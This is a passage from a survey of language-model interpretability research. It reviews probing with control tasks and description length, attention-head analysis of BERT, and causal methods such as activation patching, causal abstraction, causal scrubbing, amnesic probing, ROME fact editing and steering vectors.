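On the real tags, the linear probe and the large MLP differ by a tenth of a point, so they would look equivalent if a paper reported only this column. But the large MLP also learned nonsense tags with 92.8% accuracy, so its 97.3% on the real tags is weak evidence of what ELMo had encoded. Cutthe hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10, and accuracy on the real task barely changed, while memorising became much harder. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

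For parsing, the control rule made each word attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence. An MLP with one hidden layer found the right parent for 92.3% of words and followed the control rule for 93.0%, so its selectivity was −0.7. The simpler bilinear probe was more selective, at 6.6, but found only 89.0% of the right parents. Hewitt and Liang acknowledged that some syntactic information may need a non-linear probe.

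Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers matters for the pipeline result. A linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). They attributed this to word identity, which is easier to read from the first layer and strongly predicts a word's tag. If the same holds in BERT, parts of speech peak early partly because the early layers are closer to the input words.

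### Measuring effort in bits

Six months later, Voita and Titov argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) that accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They instead measured how many bits it takes to send someone the labels if that person already has the activations. If the activations are organised around parts of speech, a short rule will recover the tags, so the message is short. The message is much longer when the tags are random, because no short rule can recover them.

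Their easier method to implement, the online code, sends the labels in portions. The first 0.1% of the data goes out with no model at all, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ possible labels. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on what has arrived, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next portion. Then they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on to the end:

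$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the activations, $y$ is the labels, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent after portion $i$, $S$ is the number of portions, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. Sending a label takes one bit if the probe gave it a probability of 50%, and about 0.15 bits if the probe gave it 90%. A probe that learns from few examples needs fewer bits for all the later portions. The alternative, a variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, so a more complicated probe takes more bits to send.

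Voita and Titov reran Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a two-layer MLP. On ELMo's context-independent word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). With the online code, however, the random tags needed more bits to encode, at 302 kilobits compared with 173 for the real ones. On the first contextual layer, the figures were 515 and 96. The variational method also prunes neurons that the probe doesn't need. On that layer, it kept 55 and 35 neurons in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

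Across ten probe designs tested on the word vectors, accuracy was higher on the random task in eight, while code length was shorter for the real task in all ten. The accuracy ranking of ELMo's two upper layers could also change with the random seed. The first layer led by 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed and trailed by 97.38% to 97.48% with another. Some layer rankings in the probing literature rested on differences of a few tenths of a point, which makes them unreliable. Code length also separated trained layers from random ones more clearly than accuracy did, but it shows only how the activations are organised, not whether the model uses them.

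### Whether probing makes sense at all

Then came an attack on the whole preference for simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that a probe should estimate the mutual information between the activations $R$ and the labels $T$:

$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about a label before seeing the activation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) notes that the remaining uncertainty cannot be computed exactly and that every probe is an approximation. But a probe's average error in bits can never be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so any probe gives a lower limit on the information the activation carries about the label, and a better probe gives a tighter one. Proponents of this view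 argue that a researcher should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex, and that asking whether the activations encode the structure or the probe has learned the task poses a false choice.

They then argue that BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. BERT almost never gives two different words-in-context exactly the same vector, so in principle someone could recover the sentence from the activations. If so, a perfect probe would teach linguists something about language but nothing about BERT.

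Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. FastText reduced it to 0.39 and BERT to 0.23, so BERT's gain over fastText was 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. In six of the languages BERT did no better than fastText or did slightly worse, which cannot happen with perfect probes and must come from limited training data. The largest gain for grammatical dependencies was 12%, in English. Part-of-speech tagging, the most popular test in the probing literature, was not very demanding because most words have only one likely part of speech.

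Critics of control tasks also argue that the best possible strategy for random tags is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. Memorising, they point out, is part of knowing a language. Another weakness is that a good score on the control task can come partly from the model, because the random tags depend on word identity, which activations contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) later introduced a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective of those compared, although a different test in the same paper suggested that it was the most selective.

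The argument from information theory is valid, but it addresses a question that few people who use probes are asking. A scrambled file holds the same information as the lion photograph, but the information is harder to extract. Layers differ in the same way. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this and urged researchers to define "ease of extraction" properly. Code length is one such definition, and the best that the debate produced. Tools from both sides are still in use. A 2025 framework for evaluating highlight explanations relies on description-length probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to current open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Its probes predict whether patching in a given activation will succeed. Patching succeeds more often for earlier positions, so one control assigns random labels by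 position to check that the probe has learned more than the activation's position.

### Only what someone has labelled

Someone must choose the label a probe will predict before training it. Alain and Bengio wrote that inserting a probe amounts to asking whether there is any information about a certain factor in that part of the model, and they left a blank where the factor goes. *LPASS* (2025), which applies probes to models used to find security flaws in code, likewise describes the properties that probes predict as "predefined and known in advance".

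This limit matters most for a comparison with features and dictionary learning. A researcher can show that activations encode number, tense and sentence length without knowing what else they encode, or how much. If the model relies on a distinction that no linguist has named, there will be no dataset for training a probe to find it. If the model's categories overlap only partly with the human ones, a probe will still score well, and researchers will report the result under the human name. Hewitt and Manning saw a version of this problem in linguists' disagreement about which word heads certain phrases. They predicted distances partly so that the activations could depart from the textbook analysis on such points while keeping the overall tree.

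Researchers must choose a concept before they can train a probe to detect it, and neither better classifiers nor moving from layers to neurons changes this. According to Barez and colleagues, Dalvi and others used the weights of a trained probe in 2019 to identify the individual neurons that had learned a concept, but they still had to choose the concept first.

These probing studies took their labels from existing annotated corpora. Hewitt, Liang and Manning used the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English text, Tenney and colleagues drew mainly on OntoNotes, and Pimentel and colleagues used Universal Dependencies, which covers many languages. Annotators had tagged these corpora for part of speech, syntax, named entities and coreference, which were standard categories in older NLP. The labels suited the question most of these researchers were asking. Tenney and colleagues, for example,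 wanted to know whether models learn the abstractions people believe matter for language or merely complex statistics about which words occur together. A list of properties fixed in advance works for that purpose because the theory being tested supplies it. Some of this work continues in much the same form. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows Hewitt and Liang's method to build a part-of-speech control task for a dataset of African languages.

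BERT-era probing research had little reason to look for computations specific to the model, or for anything like deception. But the method isn't limited to grammar, and safety researchers now train probes on other labels to monitor models.

Probing developed independently of the safety-motivated group. Academics had described the method by 2016, and by 2019 separate teams at Stanford, Google and elsewhere were applying it to BERT and ELMo. It had therefore passed all four stages of arrival before *Zoom In* appeared. Hewitt and Manning thank Tencent, a Chinese technology company, for a gift, and Voita and Titov thank the European Research Council and the Dutch national science foundation, but neither pair names a safety funder in their paper.

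## Attention analysis of BERT-era models

Probes need labelled data and training, but researchers can plot attention weights as soon as a model has processed a sentence. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal et al., 2019) describes these weights as naturally interpretable because each one has a clear meaning: how much one word counts when the model computes the next vector for another.

### Reading an attention map

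An attention map is the table of weights $A_{ij}$ that one head produces for one input. Row $i$ shows how token $i$ divides its attention among all the tokens. If a head links verbs to their subjects, the row for "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" has its largest weight in the column for "keys". The base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so every sentence produces 144 maps. The maps also include the special tokens BERT adds to its input, a classification token at the start and a separator token after each passage.

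Most of these maps look alike, and *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva et al., 2019) found five patterns among them. In a vertical pattern, nearly every token attends to the same one or two tokens, which makes a stripe down the map. In a diagonal pattern, each token attends to the one before or after it. Some maps combine these two patterns. Others show blocks, where the input is a pair of sentences and tokens attend to their own sentence. The rest, which the paper calls heterogeneous, vary with the input.

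Kovaleva and colleagues thought the heterogeneous maps were most likely to reflect grammar or meaning. They labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained an image classifier to sort the others. Between 32% and 61% of the maps were heterogeneous, depending on the task, and they treated this as an upper limit on the share of heads that capture any structure beyond neighbouring words and special tokens. The vertical stripes fell almost entirely on the special tokens, although they had expected some to fall on meaningful words such as "not".

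### Heads that track grammar

To test individual heads, Clark and colleagues treated each one as a classifier that needs no training. For a given word, the head's answer is whichever other word gets the most weight. They compared these answers with human parses of Wall Street Journal text and with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as one to the right. These are the best heads for some of the relations:

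| Relation | Best head (%) | Best fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("the", "keys") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Object of a preposition | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Picking the best of 144 heads gives the method some advantage, but hardly enough to explain a lead of more than 40 points. For other relations the lead is small or negligible, and no single head parses well overall. One head matched mentions of the same person or thing with 65% accuracy, close to the 69% that a simple rule-based system achieved.

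To measure how much syntax the attention heads capture collectively, Clark and colleagues trained a probe on all the attention maps plus a fixed vector for each word. It found the right syntactic parent for 77% of words. A similar classifier with word vectors and distances between words but no attention reached 58%, and the probe reached 30% with attention maps from a BERT whose layers had random weights.

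### Removing heads

A head that tracks direct objects might still contribute nothing to the output. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, tested this by deleting heads from translation models. They studied the 48 heads in the encoder, the half of the model that processes the source sentence. The heads that mattered most for predictions fell into three types. Positional heads attended to an adjacent word at least 90% of the time, syntactic heads followed a particular grammatical relation, and one head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

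Voita and colleagues then multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates, and a head with a closed gate adds nothing. On an English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a 100-point score for overlap with human translations, by only 0.15 points. On film subtitles, removing 44 heads lowered it by 0.25. The specialised heads were pruned last. When 17 heads remained, every type was still present, and with further pruning some positional heads began to track syntax as well.

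Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from trained models without retraining. When they removed the 96 encoder heads of a large translation model one at a time, only 8 removals made a statistically significant difference to the score, and four of those improved it. Removing many heads at once did more damage. They could prune about 20% of the heads in the whole translation model and 40% in BERT before performance fell noticeably, and beyond that it dropped sharply. In the translation model's last encoder-decoder attention layer, keeping only the best head lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU points.

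The two studies disagree less than you would think from their percentages, because they pruned differently. Voita and colleagues pruned only the encoder in their main experiment and let the remaining heads adjust, while Michel and colleagues pruned throughout the model and allowed no adjustment. Their results also show why deleting heads one at a time can be misleading. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both look useless until someone removes both.

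Syntactic heads mattered for translation, but the evidence for BERT is weaker. Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads that linked words to their roles in a situation, such as "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". Disabling either head, by making all its attention weights equal, did not lower accuracy on any of their language-understanding tasks. Disabling some other heads improved performance by up to 1.2 percentage points, and disabling the whole first layer improved one task by 3.2 points. Two heads that did matter gave high weight to words that appeared in both sentences of a pair, so BERT may have been solving those tasks largely by matching words.

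*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) examined which BERT heads consistently survived pruning. The correlation between surviving and having a heterogeneous attention pattern was only 0.015. An interpretable attention map is therefore poor evidence that BERT needs the head.

### Whether attention explains a prediction

Other researchers wanted to use attention to explain individual decisions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that high attention on a word usually doesn't justify calling that word the reason for a decision. By their argument, a classifier could label a film review positive and put most of its attention on "brilliant" without that word being the reason for the label.

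*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) mainly tested LSTMs with a single attention layer on top. It first compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes without the word, and found weak correlations. It then changed only the trained model's attention weights, either by shuffling them or by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals. The predictions often barely changed. The paper argued that if very different weights give the same answer, the original weights cannot be treated as the explanation. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) reached a similar conclusion by erasing parts of the attention layer's input, and called the weights "only noisy predictors" of importance.

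Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A model learns its attention weights together with everything else, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them by hand, separately for each example, which doesn't show that any trained model would use the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also said that attention may offer *an* explanation without being the only one.

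To test this, they first trained models with attention fixed at equal weights. On two news datasets, these did almost as well as models with learned attention (0.960 against 0.964 on one), so those datasets could not settle the question. Next, they trained entire models to make similar predictions with different attention. Finally, they gave the attention weights from each kind of model to a simpler classifier that processes every word separately. If the weights mark important words, they should help this classifier too. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

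| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple classifier, LSTM's weights | Simple classifier, alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia (hospital records) | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST (review sentences) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

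The alternative weights worked as well as the originals for anaemia and much worse for the other three. Learned attention therefore carries information about which words matter, at least on some tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not establish the stronger claim that the weights show why a model made a particular decision. The dispute remained partly about what counts as an explanation.

It also had limited bearing on BERT, since the main experiments on both sides used LSTMs. Clark and colleagues cited Jain and Wallace but replied that their own aim was to find out what a model had learned, and that a head that tracks a grammatical relation was an important finding even if the model did not always use it. Researchers defended probes in the same way, and that defence had the same weakness.

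### Large weights on small vectors

Both sides had mostly treated the weight as the quantity to interpret. But a head multiplies each weight by a vector, and the vectors differ in size. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead. Leaving out constant terms, the contribution of token $j$ to token $i$ is

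$$\| A_{ij} \, W_O W_V \, x_j \|$$

Suppose a head is updating the vector for "are" in the keys sentence, and that vectors have only two dimensions. The numbers here are invented:

| Source token | Weight | Vector before weighting | Its length | Vector the head adds | Its length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.80 | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | (0.024, 0.032) | 0.04 |
| "keys" | 0.15 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.45, 0.60) | 0.75 |
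| "cabinet" | 0.05 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0.05) | 0.05 |

The attention map would show 80% of the head's weight on the separator, but almost all of the (0.474, 0.682) that the head adds to the vector for "are" comes from "keys". The separator contributes less than "cabinet", which has one-sixteenth as much weight.

Real differences are smaller than this but still large. In the BERT head where vector lengths varied most, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. For the separator, higher attention weights also tended to be offset by shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69), while for ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). Common words had shorter vectors too, which reduced their influence even though their attention weights were no lower. In a German–English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched words to their translations more accurately with the new measure than with weights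 alone.

Other corrections gave similar results. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) removed the part of the attention weights that has no effect on a head's output, and found fewer vertical stripes and more blocks in the remaining weights. However, none of these measures shows whether later layers use what a head adds. A head may add a long vector in a direction that doesn't affect the model's answer.

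Raw attention weights can also be nearly identical when behaviour differs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models told not to use a certain word. Where the word was hardest to avoid, the models gave it 1.1% of their attention when they failed and 1.2% when they succeeded.

### Attention sinks and outlier dimensions

In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention goes to the separator token. Clark and colleagues used inputs of up to 128 tokens with two separators, so an even spread would give each separator less than 2%. Over 90% of the separators' own attention went to themselves and each other. This counts against one explanation the paper considered, that separators collect information about the whole passage for other heads to use, because they would then be expected to attend broadly.

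Clark and colleagues suggested instead that attending to the separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function does not apply. In the direct-object head, for example, words that are not nouns attend mostly to the separator. They also found that from layer 5 onward, small changes in attention to the separator had very little effect on BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues then explained how this works. The separator's vector is very short, so even a large attention weight on it adds almost nothing.

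In September 2023, Xiao and colleagues described the same behaviour in GPT-style models, where the surplus attention goes to the first few tokens, which they named attention sinks. This happens because the softmax makes each row of weights sum to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found that a modified softmax reduces this unwanted attention in a simplified model.

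The other finding came in May 2021, when *BERT Busters*, by Kovaleva, Rogers and two colleagues, reported that a handful of dimensions in BERT's activations have very large normalisation weights, in the same positions throughout the network. Disabling these dimensions affected less than 0.0001% of the model's weights but badly damaged its predictions. In September 2021, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort at the chip company Qualcomm connected the two findings, reporting that outliers in BERT's running vectors make heads more likely to attend to the separator.

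Dettmers and colleagues described "outlier features" in much larger models in August 2022, and Sun and colleagues described "massive activations" in February 2024. Both papers cite *BERT Busters*. The Qualcomm researchers cited Clark and colleagues in June 2023, when they traced outliers to attention heads that learn to do almost nothing. The names were new, but researchers had not forgotten the earlier work. Xiao and Dettmers were trying to run large models with less memory, so interest in both findings would probably have revived even if nobody had worried about AI risk.

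### One head at a time

Attention analysis passed all four stages of arrival in 2019. Clark, Voita and Kovaleva led three teams with no authors in common. All three teams studied models that people used in practice, and BERT was then near the frontier. None of them named a safety funder. Clark's team acknowledged a Google fellowship, Voita's the European Research Council and the Dutch national science foundation, and Kovaleva's the US National Science Foundation.

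But these studies mostly described heads one at a time. The direct-object head is in layer 8, and its queries and keys depend on everything the first seven layers added to the running vectors. Its attention map shows that it finds the object, but not which earlier heads or feed-forward layers made the object recognisable. Clark's combined probe did not show this either, because it added up maps from different layers without tracing how one head's output affects another. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) came closer by tracing each token's contribution through the layers back to the input, where the vertical and diagonal patterns faded. But this measures the combined effect of the layers and does not identify which heads work together.

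Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with moving from single heads to the interaction between pairs in their work on induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) cites both Clark and Voita, so the newcomers knew at least some of the earlier research. The labels later blurred, and *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) lists Clark's grammatical heads among the findings of "mechanistic interpretability".

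## Causal interventions on a model's internals

Researchers use probes and attention maps to observe a model without changing how it runs. To learn whether the output depends on an activation, a researcher has to change that activation and let the rest of the model run. Neural networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) that a researcher can run a model on the same sentence under any intervention, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

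### Activation patching

The most widely used of these experiments, activation patching, needs two inputs that differ in one respect. Take "The keys to the cabinet" as the clean input and "The key to the cabinet" as the corrupted one. The researcher runs the model on both, saves the activations from the clean run, and records the logit difference, here the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". She then runs the corrupted input again, but at one layer and one token she overwrites the activation with the saved clean one. Everything the model computes afterwards builds on the replacement. The normalised effect is

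$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The effect is then (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so patching this one activation closes three-quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result.

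The effects of different activations need not add up to 1. If the vector at "keys" carries the plural through ten layers, patching it at any of those layers may restore the answer. The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the model can do without the original. If two heads are redundant, the first test may identify both, while the second may identify neither.

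### Correcting a recurrent network's mistakes

Academics were changing activations in language models before anyone patched them in this way. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied a two-layer LSTM on the task of predicting singular or plural verbs. Their probes showed that when the network predicted the wrong verb form, it had often encoded the subject's number poorly from the start, several words before the verb.

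"Under the Hood" (Giulianelli et al., 2018) used a probe to predict the verb's number from a network's activations just after the subject. It then used the probe's error to adjust the activations slightly, bringing the prediction closer to the right answer, before the network processed the rest of the sentence. The network's accuracy at choosing the correct verb form rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical but meaningless ones.

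The first of these gains amounts to only three more correct answers, because the test set had 41 ordinary sentences. On the 369 nonsense sentences, the gain was about 18 correct answers. The intervention also used the correct label, so it could not be used to improve a model in practice. But it showed that the probe had found something the network used, because the correction persisted through the following words and changed the choice of verb at the end.

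### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues came closer to modern patching. They took their method from causal mediation analysis, which separates the ways a treatment can affect an outcome. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them may affect the disease too. In a language model, the treatment is a change to the text, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

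Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. Vig and colleagues defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, here about 93, and split it into two parts:

- The direct effect is the change when the input says "man" but the chosen component keeps its value from the "nurse" run.
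- The indirect effect is the change when the input says "nurse" but the component takes its value from the "man" run.

Measuring the indirect effect amounts to activation patching, with "nurse" as the corrupted input and "man" as the clean one. The main difference is that Vig and colleagues divided the effect by the original ratio rather than by the gap between the two runs.

The neuron experiments used 2,873 prompts about professions. The attention-head experiments used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, and changed "she" to "he". In the small version of GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them, and the first six of those heads were in layers 4 and 5. A GPT-2 with random weights showed no such concentration. The heads also worked mostly independently, since the sum of their separate effects came within about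 11% of their joint effect. The strongest neuron effects were instead in the word embeddings and the first layer.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

We can know that a head matters for gender bias without knowing what it computes. Also in April 2020, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) tested whether BERT follows a particular algorithm. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. "Holding flowers" implies "holding plants", but "not holding plants" implies "not holding flowers". A simple algorithm solves every case by finding the relation between the two words and reversing it if the sentence contains "not".

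If BERT works this way, some activation must hold the relation between the words. Probes were little help in finding it, because they could decode the relation at 34 of the 36 locations tested. The experimenters therefore replaced the activation at one location with the activation from another example, which they called an interchange intervention. If that location holds the relation, the model's answer should stay the same when the two examples have the same relation and flip when they have opposite relations.

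They made about 7 million swaps at one location in layer 3, covering every pair among 2,678 examples, then searched for sets of examples within which every swap gave the predicted result. They found four, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 members. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since random effects should produce fewer than one in a hundred million sets larger than 20. But the largest set covers less than 4% of the data, though larger ones may exist because the search was not exhaustive. The paper's claim that BERT "partially" embeds the algorithm is about as strong as the evidence can support.

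Geiger and colleagues described their method as "not yet formally grounded". Fourteen months later, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) supplied the theory, borrowing the idea of causal abstraction from research on causality. A simple algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

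Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that location $L$ holds the sum $S$ of the first two. To test it, run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activation at $L$ with the one from (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In general, the algorithm $C$ and the network $N$ must agree for every pair of inputs $a$ and $a'$:

$$C^{S \leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{L \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

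The superscripts mean that $S$ or $L$ takes the value it would have on input $a'$.

For a real test, they used sentences with several quantifiers and negations, such as "every baker eats no bread". BERT reached 88% accuracy and an LSTM 46%. They sampled 1,000 examples that the model got right. At each candidate location, they swapped activations for all one million ordered pairs of these examples and again searched for the largest consistent set. For almost every step of the hypothesised algorithm, BERT behaved as predicted on a substantial share of the examples. The LSTM's sets were much smaller. Probes again found the relevant information nearly everywhere, while swaps found only a few locations where BERT used it. By December 2021, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* had turned the test into a training method that pushes a network towards the causal structure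 of a chosen algorithm.

### Causal scrubbing

In December 2022 Redwood Research published a similar test, causal scrubbing, on the AI Alignment Forum. The researcher again states which part of the network computes which intermediate quantity. She then replaces each part's activations with those from another input on which its quantity has the same value. She also replaces the activations her explanation treats as irrelevant with ones from random inputs. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

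Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction are nearly the same test. Both compare an explicit algorithm with a network by swapping activations between inputs. Causal scrubbing relies on swaps that should leave performance unchanged, while causal abstraction also uses swaps that should change the answer in a predicted way. Geiger, Richardson and Potts used both kinds in 2020, but they changed only one location at a time. Causal scrubbing is more demanding in one way, because it swaps activations throughout the network at once, including in parts that the explanation leaves out. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) narrowed this difference by defining recursive interchange interventions, in which one swap can depend on the results of earlier ones.

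Causal abstraction came about eighteen months before Redwood's causal scrubbing. Both methods swap activations between inputs, a technique that was more than two and a half years old when Redwood published.

### Removing a property

Swapping requires a second input with a different value of the property. Amnesic probing, which deletes the property instead, needs only one. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, started from a linear probe with weights $W$, whose rows are the directions it uses to predict, say, parts of speech. They multiplied the activation $h$ by a projection matrix

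$$P = I - W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} W$$

so that $W P h = 0$ and the probe has nothing left to work with. If the probe uses only the first coordinate, for example, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). A new probe may still find the property along other directions, so they trained another one on what remained, removed its directions too, and continued until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

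They applied this to BERT's last layer, just before it predicts a word. Removing many directions could damage any model, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. Its accuracy was this high because its input included the words it was predicting.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
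|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The results for parts of speech are convincing, because removing this information harmed BERT's word predictions far more than removing random directions did. A probe could read phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing them slightly improved BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last.

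They also concluded that dependency labels are important for predicting words, but the evidence is weak. Removing the labels took out 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing as many at random was almost as harmful. When they hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its training, accuracy was 4.7% after either removal.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by removal. Six properties are too few to conclude much from the correlation, but phrase boundaries are an example of information that is decodable but unused at that point in the model. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, so a model could keep using a property in a form that the projection misses.

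### Tracing and editing facts

Causal tracing, the patching method in the ROME paper, made these techniques much better known. Meng and colleagues wanted to find where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts such as which city the Space Needle is in. For the corrupted run, they kept the prompt but added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle". They then restored one clean activation at a time.

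Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the running vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 of those points, a normalised effect of about 0.47 when calculated from the averages. Restoring the output of feed-forward layers at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6.

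In a further experiment, Meng and colleagues froze the feed-forward layers in their corrupted state. Restoring the running vector in the lowest layers then no longer helped. Freezing attention had no comparable effect. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model look up facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence.

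Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), builds on this picture. It treats the second matrix $W$ of a feed-forward layer as a memory in which the neuron activations for a subject act as a key, and the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream is the stored value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they

1. computed a key $k_*$ by averaging the neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over many short texts,
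2. searched for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing its general idea of what the Space Needle is, and
3. changed the matrix to

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1} k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The new matrix satisfies $\hat{W} k_* = v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, minimizes the disturbance to other memories. On a standard test, accuracy on the edited facts rose from 22.2% to 99.8%, but ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so this result is weak evidence for ROME in particular. Better evidence came from a harder set of false statements, where ROME's edits carried over to rephrased questions and left facts about other subjects unchanged, while rival methods did only one of these well.

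The success of the edits did not prove that the tracing had found where the model stores its facts. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any given fact. In January 2023, Hase and colleagues reported in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. Edits often worked in layers where tracing had shown little effect.

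Tracing can still correctly identify where information passes through the model. But restoring an activation shows only that the later layers can get the answer from it, and a successful edit shows only that new weights in that layer can override the old answer. Neither result shows that the original fact was stored only in that layer.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations to change its output in a chosen way. In May 2022, Subramani, Suresh and Peters published *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, which used optimisation to find a vector that made an unmodified GPT-2 produce a particular sentence. To change the sentiment of a text, they added the difference between the average vectors for positive and negative sentences.

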